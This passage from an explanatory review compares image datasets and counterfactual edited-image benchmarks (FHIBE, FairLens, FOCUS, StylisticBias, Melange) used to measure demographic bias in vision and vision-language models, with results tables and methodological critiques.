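The recruiting companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that. Xiang and colleagues used an image generator to paint over bystanders and private details such as licence plates, which altered about 10% of the images. They found no significant change in performance on the four tasks they checked.

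The companies offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave some workers a reason to submit pictures of strangers. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. These were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them left even fewer people in some groups that were already scarce. The team checked 400 of the remaining people at random and found 14 whose pictures were online, which suggests that about 3.5% may not have submitted their own photographs.

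In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report that recruitment rules also excluded anyone who did not pass a short English test or who lived in mainland China or in four US states, including California and Texas. The resulting dataset is nearly balanced by pronoun but underrepresents older people and people with lighter skin.

The team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and rejected most of them, often because of poor quality or faulty consent forms. Checking, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total comes to about $74 per published image, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. GeoDE, a collection of photographs of objects, cost $1.08 per image, also excluding researchers' time. In *FHIBE*, an article about the project, the team says the work took over three years and was harder than expected.

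### Using records to explain errors

FHIBE records the camera model and settings, the camera's height and distance, the direction of the light, the weather, and which of 16 kinds of scene the photograph shows. It also records each person's pose, hairstyle, facial hair and makeup, and what they are doing with objects or other people. The camera supplied some of this information, annotators marked outlines and points on the body, and the people in the pictures supplied most of the rest.

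Researchers can search these records for features that accompany errors. Xiang and colleagues scored a model on every image, then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the score from the recorded features. They ranked the features by how much each improved the prediction, and fitted a single decision tree to the top few to see whether each went with better or worse scores. Separately, they searched for combinations of features that often accompanied poor results.

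The table gives some of the scores from the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). Scores run from 0 to 1 but measure something different in each task, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and face parsing means marking which pixels belong to the eyes, nose and other features.

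| Task and model | Groups compared | Scores | What went with the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face detection, RetinaFace | She/her, he/him | 0.81, 0.79 | No visible hair |
| Face verification, FaceNet | She/her, he/him | 0.60, 0.82 | More varied hairstyles |
| Face verification, CurricularFace | She/her, he/him | 0.97, 0.99 | More varied hairstyles |
| Face parsing, DML CSR | Aged 18–29, aged 60 and over | 0.83, 0.79 | Grey or white facial hair |
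| Pose estimation, ViTPose | She/her, he/him | 0.99, 0.99 | No gap |

RetinaFace had more trouble detecting men's faces, partly because some of the men were bald. Women with no visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear, which left the outline of the face clear. This gap still matters to the bald men whose faces the program misses. For face verification, the finding about hairstyles suggests that a developer could train the program to cope with changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women.

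The pose estimation test found no gap between groups, but a stricter test might. Nearly every group scored 0.98 or 0.99 because the test accepts a body point anywhere within half a head's length of the right place.

### Opposite results from two collections

FHIBE and FACET produce opposite results on skin tone and person detection. The scores below, also from the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, are average recall. This is the share of people a program finds, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely its box must fit the person.

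| Program | FACET, lightest skin | FACET, darkest skin | FHIBE, lightest skin | FHIBE, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DDOD | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

All four programs did better on lighter skin in FACET and on darker skin in FHIBE. Since the programs were the same, the reversal must come from the photographs or the labels. The labels differ because FACET's annotators judged skin tone on the Monk scale, while FHIBE's participants chose their own shade from six. But Xiang and colleagues found a more likely explanation in what the photographs showed, such as people lying down, hugging someone or having parts of their body hidden.

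For Faster R-CNN, the number of visible body points significantly predicted success. When the researchers looked only at images with many visible points, they found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. They conclude that images with partly hidden bodies account for most of the gap. This is plausible, but a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of images, so the size of the remaining gap and its margin of error would be more informative than the lack of significance.

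Without the records, a tester with one of the two collections could easily have reported a skin tone bias in the wrong direction. A tester can use the records to adjust for known differences, but only if they are accurate and complete. When two of the recruiting companies labelled the same 70 images, their agreement was 0.55 for apparent skin tone, 0.62 for lighting and 0.77 for scene, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adjustments based on these labels would therefore be incomplete.

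### Tests of vision-language models on FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues also tested CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023), two influential but now old models. They had CLIP match each picture with one of 16 texts about gender, such as "A photo of a female person" or "A photo of a person". CLIP matched 69% of people who use he/him with a text that left gender unspecified, compared with 38% of people who use she/her. The researchers interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default kind of person. CLIP also often got the gender of long-haired men wrong.

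CLIP linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural places more often than it did other people. This result is hard to interpret because more of them may have been photographed in rural places, and FHIBE has no label that separates rural from urban.

Blacking out the person in each photograph gives better evidence, because the background stays the same and a difference in settings cannot explain any change in accuracy. In this test, CLIP became more accurate at recognising indoor scenes and less accurate at recognising outdoor ones, especially when the person had African ancestry. However, the black patch itself might have affected the model.

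BLIP-2 answered questions that a photograph cannot settle. Asked why someone was likeable, it often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". Asked what someone had been convicted of, it gave answers containing words from a list of toxic terms more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use he/him. Naming a crime for anyone was clearly a fault. It is less certain that ancestry itself caused the difference, because clothing and surroundings could also have influenced the answers.

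### What still varies in FHIBE

Participants chose their own photographs, so activity, clothing and place can still vary with identity. Place almost certainly does, because about 45% of the images come from Africa and only 4% from Europe, and most people with African ancestry were probably photographed in Africa. As in COCO, a model's response to the place could therefore be mistaken for a response to the person. Adjusting for the 16 scene types would help only a little, because a home in Lagos and a home in Oslo have the same label.

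The lack of detail about clothing is a larger gap in the records. FHIBE marks which pixels show clothes, headwear or jewellery, but doesn't label whether someone is wearing a suit, a uniform or work clothes. For questions about jobs or income, the type of clothing may be the most important thing in the picture besides the face.

Many combinations of attributes are also rare. Dividing the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. Because the main participants average six images each, nine images may show only one or two people. In a comparison of two face detectors, RetinaFace did worst on men with fairly light skin and African ancestry, while MTCNN did best on women with the same skin type and ancestry. Xiang and colleagues required at least ten people per group for this comparison, but groups that small can still give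 unstable rankings.

FHIBE's pictures are also easier for models than scraped ones, and models did better on them in many tasks. People tend to be close to the camera and near the centre of the picture. FHIBE's Vendi score, a measure of diversity, is 69.6, which is higher than the scores of both versions of Casual Conversations but lower than COCO's. A model that treats groups equally in clear pictures may not do so in crowded or badly framed ones.

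### FairLens

In FairLens, Khazaie and colleagues changed the questions instead of the photographs. They used 1,505 cropped and aligned faces from UTKFace, aged 25 to 65. Each model answers 69 questions about every face, 38 multiple-choice and 31 free-text, covering hiring, law and healthcare.

Sixteen of the multiple-choice questions include the facts needed to answer them. For example, one says that the person has the experience and qualifications for a job and asks whether to invite them to an interview. The correct answer is "yes" for every face. Another 21 ask for something a face cannot show, such as whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, so the correct answer is "cannot tell". The last question asks whether the picture contains an object that someone could mistake for a weapon, and the correct answer is "no" because the pictures show only faces.

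The main measure is soundness:

soundness = answers that match the expected answer ÷ all multiple-choice answers.

Khazaie and colleagues also report how often a model assigned a role or status that could not be determined from its input. A second measure, the parity gap, is the largest difference between groups in the rate of unfavourable answers. The last two columns below are averages over the three subjects.

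| Model | Soundness, hiring (%) | Soundness, law (%) | Soundness, healthcare (%) | Unsupported roles or statuses (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 98.5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| InternVL3 | 98.4 | 79.3 | 86.7 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.0 | 82.8 | 77.5 | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.0 | 45.7 | 56.8 | 31.9 | 1.2 |
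| CogVLM | 80.5 | 68.6 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 66.6 | 26.2 | 12.3 | 82.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 54.2 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 99.0 | 6.2 |

Llama 3.2 Vision almost never answered that it could not tell. Its rate of unsupported answers differed by only 0.7 points between groups, so a test that checked only for group differences in this rate would have missed the fault.

The differences between subject areas depend partly on the mix of questions. Fifteen of the 21 hiring questions supply the facts, but none of the nine legal questions and only one of the eight healthcare questions do. A model that always gave the most favourable answer and never answered "cannot tell" would score 71% on hiring, 11% on law and 12.5% on healthcare. LLaVA-1.6's scores on hiring and healthcare are close to these figures. High soundness in hiring therefore does not show that a model can recognise when it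 lacks evidence.

Some of the reported differences between groups are also based on very few answers. InternVL3 gave unfavourable healthcare answers for 0.9% of questions about Black people and 0.1% of those about Asian people, which Khazaie and colleagues describe as a ninefold difference. With six relevant questions about each of 353 Black people and 171 Asian people, that is about 19 unfavourable answers against one. The gender gap in Qwen3-VL's hiring answers is better supported, with roughly 200 unfavourable answers about men (1.4% of questions) and 33 about women (0.3%). The study reports no confidence intervals or significance tests.

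For the free-text questions, another language model checked each answer for bias based on appearance. It flagged 1.8% of GPT-5.2's answers and 10.0% of InternVL3's, although InternVL3 had higher overall soundness. Some questions, such as what might give a mistaken impression of criminal intent, invite biased-sounding answers, so the rates may partly reflect how often a model answers such questions as posed.

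Written evidence removes doubt about the correct answer, so rejecting a qualified person is a mistake whatever their photograph shows. If a model rejects more qualified men than qualified women, though, differences between the photographs may still explain why. The men in UTKFace may smile less or be older, and the model may be responding to that. Cropping removes most of the scene but not differences like these.

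### Combining the designs

The four projects deal with different faults:

| Fault | FACET | Casual Conversations | FHIBE | FairLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People did not agree to the use | Leaves | Removes | Removes, apart from undetected fraud | Leaves |
| Onlookers guess who belongs to a group | Leaves, but keeps disagreements on skin tone | Removes for age and gender | Removes if people report truthfully | Leaves |
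| Some groups are scarce | Leaves | Reduces for some groups | Reduces, but many combinations remain small | Leaves |
| Settings differ between groups | Leaves, with some labels for adjustment | Reduces by using similar settings | Leaves, with many labels for adjustment | Reduces by cropping |
| The correct answer is unclear | Reduces by allowing two classes | Leaves for questions about jobs or character | Leaves for questions about jobs or character | Removes for multiple-choice questions |

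Using FairLens's questions with FHIBE's photographs would be an obvious improvement, and Khazaie and colleagues say their questions work with any collection that has demographic labels. However, Hutiri and Hoag say FHIBE's terms forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement and certain high-risk applications in work, education and law. The terms protect participants from uses they might not have expected, but they may also prevent auditors from using the photographs to test some of the systems that could do the most harm.

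Researchers could also photograph people in a studio, with the same clothes, pose and background for everyone. Xiang and colleagues note that in-person collection would make fraud easier to detect, but they wanted natural and varied pictures. A studio would remove most differences in setting, but the pictures would be less like those a system processes in use. Testers still could not change gender alone, because replacing a man with a woman also changes the shape of the face, the expression and everything else that differs between the two people. They would need many people in each group to average out these individual differences, and any that correlate with gender would remain.

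## Generated and edited images that change only the person

Editing an image can come closer to changing only one attribute than photographing people in a studio, because the editor starts with one picture and alters only the person in it. Jung and colleagues edited images of faces this way to study image classifiers, and other researchers have built larger sets of counterfactual images to test VLMs.

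### How researchers make a controlled set

To make images that differ only in the person shown, researchers start with a scene that stays fixed. For *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2024), Lui, Chia and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make 5,000 to 10,000 pictures for each of five occupations, including chef, doctor and pilot. They chose generated scenes over real photographs partly because their editing method worked better on generated images. They screened the pictures with a question-answering model and discarded any in which it did not identify the right occupation or flagged distorted limbs.

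To vary the person, Lui and colleagues used one program to mark the pixels showing the person, then had the generator refill that area from a new description, such as "A photo of the face of a Black firefighter". They repeated this for Caucasian, East Asian and Indian people, which gave four pictures with the same background.

Edits often fail, so researchers filter the results. Lui and colleagues ran a race classifier on the pictures and kept a set only if the classifier assigned the intended race to all four people. This left 1,200 sets per occupation, 24,000 images in total, and they asked online workers to check 4,000 of the images. The workers saw no obvious fault 85.1% of the time and chose the intended race 91.0% of the time. Because the workers checked only a sixth of the images, most of the faulty ones would have stayed in the dataset.

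Finally, the tester compares the model's outputs within each set. The edited picture provides the second output that a natural photograph lacks, so the tester can estimate the effect of the change by averaging the differences within sets. Both groups have exactly the same mix of backgrounds, so the backgrounds alone cannot create a gap.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of scenes. Suppose a model answers "yes" for the man in 36 of 48 scenes and for the woman in 30, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. If it answers "yes" only for the man in eight scenes, only for the woman in two, and gives the same answer for both in the rest, the evidence for the gap comes from just those ten scenes. A split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Including more racial groups in the same 48 scenes would add images but no new scenes.

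Lui and colleagues tested whether CLIP models and a similar model, FLAVA, could choose the right occupation. Each of the four models was about equally accurate for every racial group when the alternatives were clearly different jobs. With closer alternatives, such as "physician assistant" for a doctor, accuracy was 6.1 points lower for Black people than for Caucasian people, and 3.2 points lower for East Asian and Indian people. FLAVA had the smallest differences, but Lui and colleagues suspect that it has a smaller vocabulary and may not have learned the harder job titles well enough to confuse them.

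A weakness of this method is that the mask covers the whole person, so the generator draws new clothes as well as a new face. Two of the CLIP models labelled Black chefs "line cook" about twice as often as Caucasian chefs. If the generator tended to give Black chefs plainer jackets, the clothes could explain some of these errors. For each non-Caucasian group, Lui and colleagues looked at ten sets in which a model had classified only the Caucasian version correctly, and found that most of the pictures looked similar. This makes it more likely that the models were responding to race, but the check was small and informal.

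The generator also sometimes changed a person's apparent gender along with their race. When Lui and colleagues made a smaller sample with gender stated in each description, the models ranked in the same order.

Filtering creates a different problem, because a race classifier keeps the faces it can classify easily and the finished set contains few people whose appearance does not fit a category. Lui and colleagues tested a related concern, that the screening model might bias the results towards models trained on similar data. They kept only the scenes that every tested model had classified correctly, and the ranking again stayed the same. This check does not address the race filter. They acknowledge that the generator's training data may represent people of colour especially narrowly.

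### Earlier sets

In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith and colleagues (2023) edited real photographs from COCO. They cropped the area around each person and instructed the editor InstructPix2Pix to change the person's gender. Weak edits sometimes left the gender unchanged and overly strong ones looked unnatural, so they made versions at two strengths and filtered out the bad ones. For comparison, they also pasted faces from FairFace over the original faces.

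*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) presents PAIRS, a set of generated images of Black and White men and women in nearly identical surroundings. Many of the scenes are deliberately ambiguous. As *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025) explains, a person in scrubs in a hospital could be a doctor or a nurse, so the model must rely on something other than the setting. Fraser and Kiritchenko found gender biases, racial biases, and biases involving combinations of the two in all four vision-language models they tested.

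SocialCounterfactuals, published by Howard and colleagues in the same year, pairs generated images with text to study combinations of attributes. Chen and colleagues object that many such datasets consist of fully or heavily generated images, which may differ from real photographs and carry the generator's biases. They instead edited only the faces in real photographs.

### FOCUS and REFLECT

Chen and colleagues chose 48 photographs, eight each of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, showing one man and one woman from each of five racial groups. The dataset, FOCUS, has 480 edited images. For every edit, they gave the same instructions to keep the clothes, pose, background, expression and approximate age, and to avoid exaggerated racial features. The editor could change the hairstyle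 if the new face would otherwise look wrong.

To check the edits, they measured how much the pixels had changed. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the changes were concentrated in the face, with some leakage. They also asked GPT-4o to identify each person's race and gender in a subset of the images. It gave the intended gender every time and the intended race 97.9% of the time. This shows that a VLM can recognise the intended attributes, but not that people would agree. The score could also be high because the editor gave people unusually typical features for their group, despite the instruction to avoid caricature.

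REFLECT is a set of three tests that use these images. The first shows a model two versions of the same photograph and asks which person seems to earn more, seems more educated or would be more comfortable to approach for directions. The second shows it one image and asks it to choose a salary bracket or level of education. The third gives it a portrait and a short biography and asks it to recommend a salary.

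Chen and colleagues evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2 often chose the same option regardless of the picture, so its multiple-choice answers are a poor measure of bias. The main results for paired comparisons cover the other four models.

The ten race and gender groups make 45 pairs. The table shows how often the preferred group in each pair won, averaged over all pairs. A model with no preferences would score about 56% instead of 50%, because one group in each pair usually wins slightly more often by chance.

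| Question | Gemini (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 93 | 92 | 89 | 88 |
| More educated | 92 | 89 | 68 | 75 |
| More comfortable to approach | 68 | 72 | 76 | 79 |

The models usually chose men as the higher earners and women as the people to approach. They often chose White men as the higher earners and seldom chose Black women. GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men as more educated, while the results for Llama and Qwen were more mixed. These gaps cannot come from differences in the original scenes, because both pictures in every comparison were made from the same photograph.

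The wording of the question makes the results harder to interpret. The models were told to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgments reflected stereotypes. A model could therefore choose the White man because it had correctly identified a stereotype, and still treat job applicants equally. The models also had to pick one person, so a slight but consistent preference would look the same as a strong one.

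Chen and colleagues showed the model each pair of pictures twice, in opposite orders, and kept the result only if it chose the same person both times. They discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. The discard rate was 9% for education, 13% for income and 35% for the question about approaching someone. Pictures of men and women were kept at equal rates, but the rates for racial groups differed by about 11% on the approach question. The results for that question therefore leave out many of the comparisons most likely to trigger a refusal, and leave out more for some racial groups than for others.

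### Smaller effects in the other tasks

On the multiple-choice test, all four models with usable results gave men higher salaries on average, and gave most non-White groups lower salaries than White people. On education, however, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women, while Qwen favoured men.

Many of these gaps are uncertain. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the source photographs, the 95% interval for the average gap between genders excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question. For race, the interval excluded zero in four. Another measure, which compares the whole spread of answers between groups, was above zero in all eight, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the measure can never be negative and random variation alone pushes it above zero.

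The researchers also asked for a short reason with each answer. The reasons mentioned the picture's context in 57% of salary answers and 65% of education answers, although every group appeared in the same contexts. Reading a model's explanations would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a face had affected its answer.

The salary recommendations are closest to a real decision. Each model saw every portrait with 50 biographies for the relevant occupation, a total of 24,000 combinations. The biographies contained no names, gendered pronouns or explicit identifiers. Chen and colleagues report significance tests for three models:

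| Model | Overall effect of race (p-value) | Overall effect of gender (p-value) | Occupations with a significant race effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | below 0.001 | 0.133 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.055 | 0.349 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini | 0.470 | 0.082 | 3 of 6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that disparities persist even when only the face changes. The evidence is strong for the paired comparisons and for race in Llama's recommendations. It is weak for GPT-5's recommendations, because one significant result in 18 tests of race, gender and their combination is about what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues point out that combining occupations can cancel out effects in opposite directions, which may explain why Gemini shows race effects for cooks, nurses and teachers but not overall.

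The tests also treat each occupation's 400 combinations of a photograph and a biography as separate evidence, although each occupation has only eight source photographs. A result that depends on something unusual about those eight photographs could therefore seem more certain than it is.

### Whether the edits caused the gaps

Replacing a man's face with a woman's can leave a face that does not match the body. Chen and colleagues therefore compared edited images that kept the gender of the person in the source photograph with edited images that changed it. The gender gap in salary answers was 0.112 for images that kept the gender, 0.148 for images that changed it and 0.129 overall. Chen and colleagues take the gap in the images that kept the gender as evidence that mismatched bodies did not create the effect.

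This check has a serious limitation. In the matched subset, every image of a woman was edited from a photograph of a woman, and every image of a man from a photograph of a man. The two groups therefore no longer share the same clothes and scenes, which is the problem FOCUS was designed to avoid. A better version would use source photographs where the body gives little indication of gender.

Editing can also change a person's expression. A VLM judged that 12.1% of the images had a different expression from the most common one among edits of the same photograph. When Chen and colleagues removed these images and repeated the analysis of whom the models chose to approach, the groups ranked in nearly the same order (correlation 0.94). Differences in expression therefore do not appear to explain the ranking, although how often the models chose each group changed by about 7 percentage points on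 average.

The choice of editor seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues re-edited 12 of the photographs with an OpenAI image model and ran the multiple-choice test on both versions. The gaps ran in the same direction in 50% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model and question. For Gemini, the gender gap ran in the same direction in only half the occupations, no better than chance. The measure of differences in the spread of answers shifted by up to 0.074 on average, more than any gender difference on that measure in the main salary test.

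Chen and colleagues describe these shifts as small and note that disparities appeared with both editors. With only two photographs per occupation, random variation may account for much of the disagreement. Still, two testers who used different editors on the same photographs could report opposite gender biases in a model for the same occupation. Repeating each edit with several editors would show which findings depend on the software.

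Results could also depend on a few source photographs. Removing any one photograph left the direction of the gender gap unchanged in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question in the paired test, and in all eight in the multiple-choice test, so no single photograph produced the main results. Chen and colleagues also added software developers and construction labourers, with four photographs of each, and again found gaps that varied by model and occupation. These checks cannot establish how the models would respond to a much wider range of workplaces or countries, and Chen and colleagues do not present the gaps as estimates for the real population.

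### Which features of appearance change a model's answers

FOCUS holds clothing fixed and changes the face, whereas *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same face and changes one other feature at a time. The researchers generated 500 faces that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type, all against a white background. They made about 50 edits of each, such as adding glasses, tattoos or a beard, or changing the clothes, which produced about 25,000 images.

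Six VLMs, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA, had to choose between two words for each person, such as "wealthy" and "poor" or "honest" and "fraudulent". There were 25 pairs of words, and each model judged every image and pair 12 times with different wording orders and random seeds. The score for an edit is

shift = share of favourable answers after the edit − share before it.

If a model chose "wealthy" 6 times out of 12 before an edit and 9 times after it, the shift would be +0.25.

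Clothes had the largest effects. The typical size of the shift was 0.167 for worn or distressed clothing and 0.121 for formal or business clothing. Facial hair, makeup and glasses also had noticeable effects, while hair colour had almost none. Judgments of style and wealth changed most, and those of honesty and loyalty changed little.

Kolli and colleagues report that about 15 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift, and conclude that a small set of cues drives most of the bias. The concentration is fairly moderate, because the analysis included only 34 features. If all of them had equal effects, 27 would account for 80%. The researchers had also left out subtle edits, such as neutral lipstick, and combinations they considered inconsistent, such as some hairstyles on men, so the results describe fairly obvious and conventional changes in appearance.

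People reviewed 90% of the generated images and found that 98% of those showed only the intended change. The researchers regenerated the failures. But the clothing edits also changed the framing by design, from just the head and shoulders to the whole body. The shift for a business suit therefore includes any effect of seeing the person's full figure and a smaller face.

Comparing one outfit with another avoids this problem, because all the clothing pictures have the same framing:

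| Clothing | Shift for young people | Shift for elderly people | Difference between the ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart casual | +0.082 | +0.173 | 0.091 |
| Professional | +0.085 | +0.163 | 0.078 |
| Casual | +0.021 | +0.097 | 0.076 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | +0.017 | 0.084 |

Young people scored 0.149 higher in smart casual clothes than in streetwear, which is good evidence that clothing itself affects the models. The increase in the last column is similar for every outfit, so it could come from the wider framing, which makes signs of age in the face harder to see. Kolli and colleagues instead interpret it as a stronger effect of clothes on judgments of elderly people.

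These results help explain how clothing could distort a test on ordinary photographs. Suppose that, in a collection, the share of men wearing smart casual clothes is 20 percentage points higher than the share of women, and the share wearing streetwear is 20 points lower. With a difference of 0.149 between the outfits, clothing alone would add about 3 percentage points to the gap in favourable answers, which is similar to the gaps Hirota and colleagues measured on COCO.

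The same feature can also have opposite effects on men and women. Long hair lowered the score for men by 0.021 and raised it for women by 0.006, and multiple piercings followed the same pattern. An average over everyone would hide these effects. A tester also could not adjust for hair length with one number, because its effect depends on the person's apparent gender.

Kolli and colleagues also compared the original faces and found that average scores varied more between age groups and body types than between ethnic groups or genders. Unlike the edits, these comparisons involve different generated people. If the generator gave elderly people sadder expressions, for example, the models might have responded to the expressions rather than to age.

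### Melange and questions without an answer

*Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tested 23 open models on a much larger set of generated images. It started with BBQ, a written test that describes two people and asks a question that can't be answered from the description, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. For example, the test says that a man and a woman arrived late to a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary.

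Rezaei and colleagues turned these descriptions into 12,640 picture scenarios about age, gender, appearance, wealth, race, religion and disability. They generated the background and each person separately with a program called Flux, then combined them. Each scenario has ten pictures, making 126,400 in total. The two people in a picture are different characters rather than edits of the same one, so the researchers controlled for other differences by matching them. In a scenario about wealth, for example, the two had to belong to the same broad categories of age, gender and race.

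The score is the share of answers that say the question has no answer. It fell from an average of 79% with written descriptions to 50% with pictures, a drop of 0.291 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop varied widely between models:

| Model | "Cannot tell" with text (%) | "Cannot tell" with pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.6 | 54.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 90.9 | 38.4 |
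| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.7 | 6.6 |

Adding a neutral written description of the scene raised the score with pictures by only 0.047 on average. Pictures made the models guess more often than text did, but when the models picked a person, they gave the stereotypical answer about 73% of the time with pictures, compared with 85% with text.

A model might answer "cannot tell" because it cannot detect the difference between the two people. Rezaei and colleagues checked this by asking seven models direct questions, such as which person looked wealthier. The models were right 90% to 93% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision was among the most accurate, although it almost never declined to answer the main questions. Poor visual recognition therefore does not explain the differences between models. The models may also have been trained on BBQ's questions and learned the expected answers in written form, which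 could explain the overall drop. The study does not rule this out.

The pictures contain cues that the researchers did not want. The models could identify a person's religion 84.8% of the time, which Rezaei and colleagues attribute to visible markers that the generator added, such as headwear. The religion questions therefore partly test how models respond to stereotyped clothing. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not control facial expressions or clothing colour. If the generator made poor people look sadder than rich people, a model answering a question about wealth could be responding to the expression.

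Their screening may also make the attributes unusually easy to see. They generated 50 candidates for each character, used a Qwen model to discard those with problems such as a hidden face, and had people check that the rest matched the description. This makes the pictures more likely to match their labels, but it also makes the test less informative about ordinary people whose wealth or religion is not obvious from their appearance.

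### Changing the text and keeping the image

An image editor can add a wheelchair or a hearing aid, but many disabilities have no visible sign. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing only the written request. They asked 15 models to describe each of 200 images from PAIRS ten times. One request was neutral, and in each of the other nine they told the model that the person might have a disability from a different category, such as vision, mobility or mental health.

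The picture stays the same, so editing faults cannot explain a change in the description. In one example from the study, a neutral description mentions a person working in a tidy office. When the request mentions mental health, the description calls the person "withdrawn and tense", although nothing in the picture supports this. A language model compared the two descriptions and judged whether the second contained unsupported claims.

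The rate of such claims ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 94.3% for Gemma-3-4B. GPT-4o's rate was low partly because it declined to give a full description in 42% of cases. Open stereotypes were less common, reaching about 10% in the worst model. The models speculated most about White men and least about Black women. Since PAIRS places these groups in similar scenes, differences in setting are unlikely to explain this pattern.

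The request may have encouraged speculation by telling the model to describe the person "considering they may have" a disability, which a model could reasonably interpret as an instruction to use that information. More careful instructions reduced Gemma-3-4B's rate from 94.3% to 31.9%. The study gives good evidence that mentioning a disability can distort descriptions, but it does not show how models respond to people who look disabled. Panda and colleagues leave visible signs such as assistive devices to future work.

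### Diversity-washing, consent and privacy

Generators can fill gaps in coverage at little cost, but Whitney and Norman (2024) warn in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that the resulting dataset may only look diverse, a problem they call diversity-washing. One of their examples is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 artificial faces built from scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans showed Black men, and some other groups had even fewer scans. Software can combine and alter these scans in thousands of ways, but the new faces do not add the features of people who were never scanned.

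In their main example, one of them requested faces of random race from Synthesis AI's software for an evaluation of face recognition. The software returned mostly White men and women, and lacked options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. The dataset looked balanced at first glance because it had equal numbers of men and women.

The same criticism applies in part to counterfactual images. FOCUS has 48 images for each of its ten groups, but they all come from the same 48 photographs, and the editor determines what a Latino or Middle Eastern face looks like. A company could truthfully say that it had tested its model equally on ten groups, even though the test covered only a narrow range of people in each. This objection is strong if the tester wants to claim that a model works well for everyone in a group, but weaker if the tester wants to know whether the model ever responds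 to a change of face.

Whitney and Norman's other concern is consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data. Its cases have usually depended on showing that people did not properly agree to the use of their data. Training on generated faces can make this harder to show, because the faces belong to nobody and may be difficult to trace to the original photographs. The people in those photographs also lose any say in how others use the results.

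Kolli and colleagues say that generated faces avoid the privacy and consent problems of real photographs and do not represent any real individual. This is an advantage when an AI system is asked whether someone looks poor, fraudulent or unattractive, because few people would want a public dataset to attach such questions to their own picture. Generated faces also involve no participants who might later withdraw, as those in FHIBE can.

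The two positions are partly about different people. Generated faces protect the people who would otherwise have appeared in the test, but not those whose photographs trained the generator. The protection is also incomplete because, as Whitney and Norman point out, generators sometimes reproduce their training data. Editing a real photograph protects people even less, because the body, clothes and setting remain even when the face changes.

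Whitney and Norman accept some uses of synthetic data and consider it necessary for their own evaluation of face recognition. They suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves, using material that people have agreed to share. For a test that uses counterfactual images, members of a group could choose the source photographs, reject edits that look like caricatures and decide which features should stay fixed. This would give them some control over how the test represents them, but the images would take longer and cost more to produce.

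## The same models tested on photographs and on generated images

Few researchers have tested the same model on both photographs and generated images. In some of these tests, the model showed a gap on one kind of image but not the other.

### Gender classifiers and the parliamentarian portraits

Balakrishnan and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2020 to find out whether skin tone caused the high error rate for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. They trained two gender classifiers of the same standard design, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, and ran both on their own copy of the parliamentarian portraits. Like the commercial services, both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women.

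The researchers then ran the classifiers on faces generated by StyleGAN2. People labelled 5,000 random faces, and the researchers used these labels to work out which changes to the generator's input numbers altered skin tone, hair length or gender. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so they adjusted each change to affect the other attributes as little as possible. They made a grid of eight faces from each of 1,000 starting points, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and man or woman.

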